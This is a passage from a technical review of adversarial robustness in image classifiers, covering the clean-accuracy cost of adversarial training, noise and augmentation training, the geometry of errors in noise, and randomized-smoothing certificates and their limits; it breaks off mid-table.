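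The measurement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because finite samples in high dimensions are nearly always far apart. In 50,000 examples drawn from Tsipras and colleagues' model with 10,000 weak features, practically any two would differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. The examples would easily pass Yang and colleagues' test, even though the two goals provably conflict in that model. People's ability to name the objects in perturbed images is better evidence that the goals are compatible. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore.

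Current methods generalise badly, so they are still far from whatever limit exists. Yang and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network withstood a ten-step PGD attack on 93.5% of training images but only 43.5% of test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised TRADES's robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% without reducing clean accuracy, but did not improve plain PGD training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to poor generalisation and emphasises the amount of training data. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024), Shi, Liu and Cao proved that on well-separated data some networks can fit the perturbed training images almost perfectly and still generalise well. Their proof constructs such networks, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would find them.

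### The measured cost

Papers on defences usually report a network's clean accuracy but not what the same design achieves after ordinary training. Bunzel made this comparison in July 2026 for the networks on four RobustBench leaderboards. The table gives the average shortfall in clean accuracy.

| Leaderboard | Defended networks | Average clean accuracy | Shortfall against the same or a similar architecture | Shortfall against exactly the same architecture |
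|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points (41 networks) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points (30 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points (10 networks) |

Bunzel found comparisons for 184 of the 186 networks, but 94 of these comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. This substitution matters most for CIFAR-100, where the exact matches give a noticeably smaller gap. The ordinary accuracies also come from different papers with different training recipes.

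The loss in accuracy is larger for someone free to choose any classifier. The ten most robust ImageNet networks average 77.94% accuracy on clean images, 13.1 points below the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's data.

The averages also mix old and new methods. A WideResNet-28-10 from 2023, trained with 20 million added synthetic images, has 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard's undefended network of the same design has 94.78% and 0.0%. If all errors count equally, the defended network makes fewer errors when more than about 3.4% of inputs are adversarial. Mądry and colleagues' network breaks even with the same undefended network at about 15%. Yang and colleagues note that a self-driving car will meet ordinary street signs far more often than adversarial ones, so a loss of a few points in clean accuracy can determine whether anyone uses a defence.

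### Attacks outside the trained budget

In exchange for that loss of clean accuracy, adversarial training protects against one kind of perturbation. On MNIST, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell sharply once the L-infinity budget went slightly past the 0.3 used in training. This happened because only three of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and each one set every pixel value below some threshold to zero. That removed small changes to blank pixels, but larger ones could get through.

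The same network seemed to withstand L2 perturbations as large as 4.5, but that test used PGD, which follows the gradient. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a network of the same design and added attacks that need no gradient. Its accuracy was 11.3% at an L2 budget of 2. An L2 attacker can push a few blank pixels past the threshold, but the gradient below the threshold is zero, so PGD has nothing to follow. Adversarial training had caused gradient masking against attacks that were not used in training.

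Tramèr and Boneh found similar gaps on CIFAR-10. They trained a network against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255, and it kept 71.0% accuracy under those attacks. Its accuracy was about 9% against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels, barely above an undefended network's 5.9%. It was about 19% under an L1 attack, which limits the total size of the changes and so allows large changes to a few pixels. L-infinity training also doesn't ensure robustness to stickers and patches.

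The model with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones shows how robustness to one attack can prevent robustness to another. An attacker allowed a total change of 2 (an L1 attack) can reverse the sign of the strong feature, x₁. Reversing the sign of the weak features' average would take a total change of about 300, so a classifier that relies on them is safe from this attack, but not from an L-infinity attack of 0.06. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier in this model can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks.

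Real networks do better than the model suggests. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on the L-infinity or rotation attack, whichever was worse for each image. The network kept 65.7% accuracy against an attacker who could use either. An attack that combined weaker versions of both lowered accuracy to 56.0%. The computation needed for such training also grows in proportion to the number of attacks it includes.

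Researchers now test defences on more than the attacks they were trained or tuned on. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains networks against L-infinity attacks and evaluates them across six datasets on 23 kinds of input, including images perturbed by AutoAttack in three norms and images with common corruptions. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that a purification defence tuned only on L-infinity attacks kept 65.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 budget of 12 and 73.57% at an L2 budget of 1. Those figures may be too high, since better attacks substantially lowered the accuracy first reported for an earlier purification defence.

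Adversarial training can help someone attack other defended networks. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, perturbations from an ordinarily trained copy of their wide network left the adversarially trained version with 86.0% accuracy, while those from a second adversarially trained copy lowered it to 64.2%. Against an undefended target, perturbations from the ordinary copy were far more damaging. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 networks of several designs and found that the adversarially trained ones consistently produced perturbations that transferred better to other defended networks. Publishing the weights of a robust network may therefore give attackers a better substitute model for black-box attacks on similar systems.

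## 2016 to 2021: random noise and data augmentation in training

Unlike adversarial training, adding random noise to the training images takes almost no extra computation, and it teaches a network to tolerate a lot of noise. The network can still fail under a tiny adversarial perturbation, mostly for geometric reasons.

### Random and worst-case changes near a boundary

To cross a flat decision boundary, random noise must be about √n times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation, where n is the number of input values. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that this also holds for boundaries with low enough curvature.

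A rough calculation shows how low the curvature must be. Suppose an image with n pixel values lies at a distance D from a boundary shaped like a sphere of radius R. A step in a random direction runs nearly parallel to the boundary, so it must be about D√n long to cross it. Over that distance the sphere bends away from a flat surface by about (D√n)²/2R, or D²n/2R, which is small compared with D only if R is much larger than Dn/2. For a CIFAR-10 image 0.2 from the boundary, Dn/2 is about 300, while no two possible images are more than 55 apart, so the boundary must be very nearly flat in most directions.

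Fawzi and colleagues tested a version with a weaker flatness condition, in which the attacker chooses the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The predicted length is D√(n/m), so an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions should need a perturbation ten times the minimum length. On four networks, including VGG-19 on ImageNet, the measured lengths averaged 4% to 10% above this prediction. A perturbation ten times the minimum can still be invisible on ImageNet, so random noise with a small adversarial component can fool a network without being noticed. Fawzi and colleagues changed a photograph's label to "pineapple" by adding an imperceptible pattern made of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

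### Predicting adversarial examples from errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry in the other direction, to predict the distance to the nearest error from a network's error rate in noise. Gaussian noise of scale σ adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to each input value. Its component along any single direction also has standard deviation σ, however many inputs there are. If a flat boundary lies at a distance D, the network errs whenever the component towards the boundary exceeds D. The error rate is then

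μ = Φ(−D/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for the distance gives

D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so at σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. Typical noise at this σ on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. A network can withstand 99% of random changes of length 5.5 and still fail under a deliberately chosen change 24 times shorter.

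Lowering the error rate on noisy images increases the distance to the nearest error very slowly. At one error in a million noisy images, the L2 distance is still only 0.48, just inside the standard limit of 0.5.

To test whether real networks follow this formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise scale at which each test image had a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for its nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary, noise-based and adversarial training, and ImageNet networks with ordinary and noise-based training. Most images fell close to the line for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. In one ImageNet example, a panda image with noise at σ = 0.08 was labeled "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of samples. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to that class, and PGD found it at 0.189. An untargeted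 attack found a different wrong class only 0.024 away, so the error rate for one class under noise may not indicate the distance to the nearest error of any class.

They concluded that adversarial examples and errors in noise have a common cause. The network misclassifies a region of inputs close to the image, which random noise occasionally hits and an attack finds directly. On this view, the boundary needs no strange property for adversarial examples to be so close. That seems right as an account of the distances, but it doesn't explain why the networks make so many errors in noise.

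Part of the argument holds even if the boundary is not flat. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if at least a share μ of an image's noisy copies are errors (with μ below one half), the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). So at a 1% error rate and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, for any classifier. The networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to this limit, so the nearest errors could be much farther from their noisy images only if the error rate in noise fell. The theorem does not cover the clean image, for which the prediction still depends on the shape of the boundary.

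Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which blocks small L-infinity perturbations by zeroing faint pixels, is a clear exception. It classified 78.2% of digits correctly under Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When the noise turned random pixels black, Mądry's network classified 27.5% correctly and the ordinary network 81.4%.

Measuring accuracy on noisy images is still a useful check on a proposed defence, and it takes little compute. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that later attacks had broken, including random resizing and padding, and none improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise.

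### Training on noise

The usual test of how well a network tolerates ordinary image damage comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to the test images of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, creating ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. A network's score is an average over all the corruptions, which are not tailored to the network as an attacker's perturbations would be.

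Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared four kinds of training on CIFAR-10-C. For Gaussian training, they added noise to every training image, at a scale drawn at random between 0 and 0.1. AutoAugment applies a mixture of image operations that an automatic search selected for accuracy on clean images. The researchers removed its brightness and contrast operations because CIFAR-10-C tests those.

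| Training | Clean images | All corruptions | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 77% | 68% | 57% | 90% | 82% |
| Gaussian noise | 94% | 83% | 92% | 80% | 72% | 57% |
| Adversarial | 87% | 81% | 83% | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| AutoAugment | 97% | 86% | 78% | 76% | 95% | 95% |

Training with Gaussian noise raised average accuracy by six points but lowered accuracy in fog by 18 points and accuracy on contrast changes by 25. Ford and colleagues found that it also moderately improved accuracy under PGD attacks, though less than adversarial training did.

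The benefit of training on noise depends on its scale and on how many of the images are noisy. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, noted that Gaussian noise of a fixed scale σ nearly always has about the same length, σ√n, where n is the number of input dimensions. Training on it therefore lowers the average loss on a thin shell around each image but does not guarantee a low loss inside the shell. When they trained a network only on noise at σ = 0.05, its loss was lowest near that scale and rose when there was less noise. Leaving half of each batch clean, in a run with σ = 0.1, largely fixed this. The best network trained with half-noisy batches reached 85.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, against 80.5% for the best one trained with noise on every image. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for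 Image Classification* (2026), which compared several noise types, also found that small amounts of noise in training help on noisy images, while high intensities reduce accuracy.

Adversarial training also covers the inside of the ball, because it minimises the loss at the worst point within the budget. Kireev and colleagues found that it helps most against corruptions when the budget is small. On CIFAR-10-C, a network trained at 1/255 scored 82.7%, while one trained at the standard 8/255 scored 73.8%, slightly below ordinary training. This may explain why earlier results conflicted, since according to Kireev and colleagues, earlier studies had used published robust networks without adjusting the budget. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), for instance, found that adversarial training could strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C. Training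 for the best accuracy on corrupted images should therefore differ from training for the best accuracy under attack.

### A trade between frequencies

Yin and colleagues explained the losses in fog and low contrast by splitting images into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Gaussian noise has much more of its energy in the high frequencies than natural images do, while fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency.

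They added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an L2 norm of 4, and measured the error rate. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian and adversarial training made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. In a related test using random noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two. Both methods evidently made the network rely less on fine detail and more on broad structure.

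Training on low-frequency noise did not protect a network against fog, although the frequency account suggests that it would. Yin and colleagues generated noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency and trained a network on it. Accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily but not low ones, which hold most of the content of natural images. The frequency account therefore explains robustness to noise and blur better than robustness to fog. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) lists it among several current explanations of corruption robustness, and notes that large evaluations have contradicted some of the assumptions about network biases behind such explanations.

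Adversarial perturbations also aren't confined to high frequencies, so a filter can't simply remove them. PGD perturbations for the ordinary network contained more high frequencies than natural images do, but those for the adversarially trained network had a spectrum similar to that of natural images. The ordinary network also made errors at nearly every frequency, so an attacker could search among the frequencies that a filter lets through. This helps explain why JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, failed as a defence.

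### More varied augmentation, tested under attack

Because each kind of noise protects against only some corruptions, later methods used more variety. *AugMix* (2019) passes an image through several random chains of simple operations and blends the results, which keeps the image recognisable. An extra loss term penalises the network for giving different outputs on different versions of the same image. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) instead blends training images with fractals and other intricate pictures.

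Hendrycks and colleagues tested these and other methods on CIFAR-10 against both corruptions and a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the standard one. They used AugMix without its extra loss term.

| Training | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under PGD at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.6% | 8.7% |
| CutMix | 73.5% | 7.9% |
| AutoAugment | 77.8% | 4.9% |
| AugMix | 87.6% | 13.2% |
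| PixMix | 90.5% | 17.9% |

AugMix and PixMix removed more than half of the errors on corrupted images, but the networks still misclassified more than 80% of images under a weak attack. AutoAugment improved accuracy on corrupted images but made the network easier to attack. On ImageNet, an attack with the same perturbation budget reduced every tested network to zero accuracy.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found a similar separation in vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. When an internal layer was narrowed by a factor of five, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in step with clean accuracy, while adversarial robustness was uniformly low across widths. The paper presents this as evidence that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. It is weaker evidence against a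 link between noise errors and adversarial examples, because robustness was already too low to fall much. The flat-boundary formula also predicts little change here. If the CIFAR-10-C errors had come from Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, the formula would put the nearest error less than 0.1 away even in the widest network.

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) adds noise to a network's internal activations and shapes it to match how they vary when the input changes. Noise modelled on the network's response to Gaussian noise protected against white-box attacks about as well as noise modelled on its response to adversarial examples, which fits Ford and colleagues' view. But robustness to one natural change, such as blur, mostly did not carry over to others.

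### CutMix inside adversarial training

CutMix replaces part of an image with part of another and mixes the two labels in proportion to their areas. On its own it does nothing for robustness, as the table shows. Inside adversarial training it can help by reducing robust overfitting, the decline in robust test accuracy late in training. Rice and colleagues had seen no gain over early stopping from similar augmentations, but Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, got one by adding weight averaging. Alongside the weights θ, they kept a running average θ′, updated after each training step:

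θ′ ← 0.999 θ′ + 0.001 θ

They tested with θ′, which mostly reflects the last few thousand steps. The table gives robust accuracy for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under a set of attacks similar to AutoAttack.

| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Padding and random cropping | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | 52.5% | 57.5% |

Rebuffi and colleagues explain the benefit of combining CutMix with weight averaging as that of an ensemble that needs little extra computation. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays level late in training instead of falling, but the network keeps changing which images it gets right. On the 10,000 test images, each of three snapshots from one run made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made. Averaging the weights approximately averages the snapshots' predictions, so many of these errors cancel. With cropping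 alone, the later snapshots are worse, and including them makes the averaged network worse. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks raised robust accuracy by 3.8 points, which supports the ensemble explanation.

MixUp, which blends whole images, gained only 0.9 points over cropping with weight averaging. The researchers suspect that blending destroys the fine local detail that CutMix preserves within each patch.

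With CutMix, the largest network's robust accuracy rose from 57.17% to 60.07%, and its clean accuracy rose from 86.02% to 87.25%. A much smaller ResNet-18 gained 1.8 points of robust accuracy but lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy, perhaps because it lacked the capacity to fit the harder images. None of these networks trained on outside data, and later work raised the scores further with generated training images.

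## 2018 to now: randomized smoothing and its limits

Randomized smoothing adds noise both during training and when the network is in use. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. A small perturbation can shift the vote only slightly, so a large enough majority proves that no perturbation below a certain length changes the result. Training on noisy images alone gives no such guarantee for any particular input.

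### A certificate from data privacy

The first guarantee of this kind for ImageNet came from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics from a database without revealing much about any one record. It requires enough randomness that changing one record hardly changes the distribution of the results. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records.

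Write s(x) for the average score of a class over the noise. If the noisy network meets the standard with parameters a and b for perturbations up to length L, every class satisfies

s(x) ≤ eᵃ s(x + δ) + b

The same bound holds with x and x + δ exchanged. Applying it once to the top class and once to its strongest rival shows that the top class stays on top if

top score > e²ᵃ × (largest other score) + (1 + eᵃ)b

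With Gaussian noise of scale σ added to the pixels, L can be as large as σa/√(2 ln(1.25/b)), for a up to 1.

Lecuyer and colleagues certified 60% accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.1 on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell by 8.5 points on ImageNet and 9.2 on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they added the noise in a small separate network in front of a pretrained classifier, so they did not have to retrain the large network from scratch. The guarantee was valid but loose, because the smoothed classifier was always more robust than the formula indicated.

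### The smoothing theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact radius. Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise of scale σ is added to the input. Suppose f gives the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then g returns the same class for every perturbation with an L2 length below

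R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The runner-up cannot have more than 1 − p_A, and substituting that value gives the simpler and slightly more cautious R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the top class has a probability of 0.99 at σ = 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and the radius is 1.16. Lecuyer and colleagues' formula gives about 0.28 for the same votes.

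The proof looks for the base classifier that would make the vote collapse fastest. With two classes, it goes as follows:

1. Fix a perturbation δ. Moving from x to x + δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, so some points become more likely and others less. The ratio of new to old probability density depends only on a point's position along the direction of δ.
2. Suppose f gives class A to a share p_A of the original cloud. To make that share fall as far as possible, f should give class A to the points that lose the most probability, which are those farthest back along δ. These points fill a half-space, with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
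3. That boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, and the perturbation moves the centre of the cloud towards it by ‖δ‖. The new share of class A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. The share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

In the example, a perturbation of length 1 can lower the share from 99% to 63% at worst, and one of length 1.16 can lower it to 50%.

Ford and colleagues' estimate of the distance to an ordinary network's nearest error has the same form, but it assumes a flat decision boundary. A flat boundary is the worst case for the smoothed classifier, so the estimate becomes a guarantee. The theorem makes no assumption about f, so it applies to networks of any size and design. R is the largest radius that the vote shares alone can guarantee, because the half-space classifier produces the same shares and fails just beyond R.

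### Certification by sampling

The true probabilities are out of reach for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the commonest class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate class.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% certainty.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain, which means giving no answer.

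The second batch has to be fresh because the class that came out on top in the first may have done so partly by chance. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.989, which lowers the radius at σ = 0.5 from 1.163 to 1.145. The sampling leaves at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate for a given image is wrong.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would require about 24 million copies, all with the same label.

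Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. The certificate rules out a different class within the radius R, but an attacker can still make the classifier abstain more often, because a perturbation slightly shorter than R may leave the top class with barely more than half of the votes.

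### Base classifiers that tolerate noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier but is useful only if that classifier recognises noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same noise that they used for the vote. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured the effect of such training at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, smoothing an ordinarily trained network gave 8.4% accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing, and smoothing a noise-trained network gave 63.4%. On ImageNet the figures were 0.4% and 56.5%.

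Later work kept the theorem and improved the base classifier. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) introduced an attack on the smoothed classifier itself and used it for adversarial training. The resulting classifiers had significantly better L2 certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than all earlier ones. Adversarial training and smoothing can therefore be combined, and the theorem provides the guarantee that adversarial training lacks.

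*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a denoiser, a network trained to remove the noise, in front of an unmodified classifier. The denoiser and classifier together count as f, so the theorem still applies. The method could therefore certify existing classifiers, including commercial ones that outsiders can reach only through an online service. Its certified accuracy fell slightly short of Cohen and colleagues' when the denoiser's designers had access to the classifier's internals, and further short when they did not.

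Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a pretrained diffusion model. As *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains, the method picks the stage of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ, then denoises in a single step, because running the usual sequence of steps for every noisy copy would be slow. Without any training, Carlini and colleagues certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, which was 14 percentage points above the best earlier result by any method and 30 above earlier denoised smoothing.

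### A separate noise level for each image

A small noise scale σ preserves accuracy but caps the certified radius, while a large σ allows larger radii but causes more of the noisy copies to be misclassified. The best σ differs from image to image, but the theorem doesn't directly allow choosing it separately for each one, because it assumes the same σ at x and at every perturbed version of x, and an attacker's perturbation might change the choice.

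Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, solved this by certifying the choice of σ as well. A first smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list and certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. A second smoothed classifier then uses that σ to classify the input and certifies its own radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two. The probabilities of a sampling error in the two stages add up, so each stage is allowed half of the permitted 0.1%. Sun and colleagues also machine-checked their proofs in Lean.

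The tables give certified accuracy by L2 radius. Multiscale is an earlier method that also adapts σ to the image. Sun and colleagues ran every method except Cohen and colleagues' with 10,000 noisy copies, which caps the radius at about 3.2σ. The CIFAR-10 figures for Cohen and colleagues' method come from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026). At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, Lin and colleagues measured almost the same accuracy.

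| CIFAR-10 | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.25 | 75.3% | 43.4% | 26.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 65.2% | 41.3% | 32.4% | 14.7% | 0% |
| Carlini and colleagues, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Carlini and colleagues, σ = 1 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
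| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

| ImageNet | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 67% | 49% | 37% | not listed | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Carlini and colleagues, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
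| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Cohen and colleagues report 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 2, and they list the noise level as σ = 0.5. But 100,000 noisy copies of an image can't certify a radius above 1.9 at that noise level, so the figure probably comes from σ = 1. They also report 12% certified accuracy at a radius of 3.

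Sun and colleagues' method does better than Multiscale at most radii and takes about 60% more time than ordinary smoothing. On ImageNet, however, Carlini and colleagues' fixed noise scales do better than Sun and colleagues' method, with σ = 0.5 ahead at every listed radius up to 1.5 and σ = 1 ahead at 2.0. Adapting σ lets one classifier cover the whole range of radii, and on CIFAR-10 it also does better than the fixed scales at the largest radii. Most of the progress since 2019 has come from better base classifiers.

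### The dimension barrier

All of these radii are L2 lengths, while most work on adversarial training uses L-infinity budgets. A perturbation of L2 length R, spread evenly over an image's n values, changes each by R/√n. An L2 radius of 1.16 therefore guarantees safety against changes of up to 5.3/255 per value on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with 150,528 values, the same radius covers only 0.76/255, less than one step on the pixel scale.

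An L2 certificate would need a radius of about 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on ImageNet to cover the standard L-infinity budgets. Sun and colleagues certify 8.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.75. A small five-layer network on RobustBench, trained for L-infinity certification, reaches 32.24% at the standard L-infinity budget. On ImageNet, because the certified radius is capped at 3.8σ, σ would have to be at least 1.6, more than the whole range from black to white.

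A better calculation from the same vote shares can't enlarge the region that Gaussian smoothing certifies. Cohen and colleagues proved that this region, an L2 ball, is already the largest possible. Any perturbation outside it, including one that changes every pixel slightly, would fool the smoothed version of some base classifier with the same vote shares.

Cohen and colleagues hoped that other noise distributions would suit other norms. In 2020, papers by groups led by Avrim Blum, Aounon Kumar and Greg Yang showed that this is largely not the case for L-infinity. Certifying a budget of ε from vote shares requires noise of order ε√n on each value, whatever the noise distribution. Lecuyer and colleagues had already tried L-infinity certificates in 2018 and concluded that their bounds were too loose for a practical defence.

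Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, which softens the barrier. If someone doubles an image's width and height by copying pixels, a classifier can average each block of four, which halves the noise. It can then use twice the σ and certify twice the L2 radius, so the guarantee per pixel stays the same. This helps only to the extent that the extra pixels are redundant. ImageNet's 1,000 classes depend partly on fine detail, and the accuracy of their classifiers on clean images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

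### Classes that shrink

Heavy noise also affects classes unequally. Suppose the base classifier assigns the label "frog" to every CIFAR-10 input within a distance of 5 from some frog image, and other labels outside that ball. It is very robust at that image, since no perturbation shorter than 5 changes its prediction. But noise at σ = 0.25 has a length of about 14, so nearly every noisy copy of the image lands outside the ball. The smoothed classifier therefore mislabels the image, although the base classifier labels it correctly.

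Jeet Mohapatra and colleagues proved in 2020 that bounded regions like this one shrink as σ grows, which lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others. They also found that training on noise does not necessarily prevent this. Average certified accuracy may not reveal that the smoothed classifier almost never predicts a particular class.

### Fewer passes through the network

Certification takes a lot of computation. On one 2018 graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 64 days, and they certified a sample of 500. In 2026, several groups proposed ways to reduce the computation, but the resulting certificates don't always guarantee the same thing.

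Lin and colleagues' method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, replaces most of the noisy passes with a calculation. It runs the network once on the clean image and uses the network's derivatives to estimate how noise would spread the logits. It then fits a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities, draws 100,000 samples from it, and applies the usual formula for the radius. This cuts the time per image from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, it cuts the time for a small network from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds.

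Lin and colleagues write that the method preserves formal guarantees, but their statistical bound covers samples from the fitted distribution, not the network's real votes on noisy images. The derivatives describe the network well only for small changes, but noise at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28 on CIFAR-10. Their theorem on the error of the fit compares two approximate distributions, so it doesn't bound how far the fitted distribution is from the real votes.

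Their own results show how large the gap can be. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, they report 85.4% certified accuracy at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1. Certifying a network trained in the same way with real votes gives 8.4% and 0.0%. The reported figures can't plausibly describe the unsmoothed network either, since attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5 reduce the ordinary network on RobustBench to zero accuracy. The method gives a fast estimate, but the estimate appears to be badly wrong for networks trained without noise.

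Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, openly weaken the guarantee. They replace the computationally heavy certificate with a faster test, called a proxy. For example, a proxy might check whether the network's top score on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. They use a sample of unlabelled images to set the threshold so that the rate of false approvals stays below a chosen α. A false approval is an input that the proxy accepts even though a perturbation has changed its prediction.

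The smoothing theorem still does some of the work, because it limits how much an attacker can raise the rate of false approvals. For α = 5%, a radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the rate on noisy but unattacked images has to stay below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) ≈ 2.7%

and the theorem then ensures that no attack within the radius lifts it above 5%.

| ImageNet, radius 0.14, σ = 0.5 | Images approved | Passes per image |
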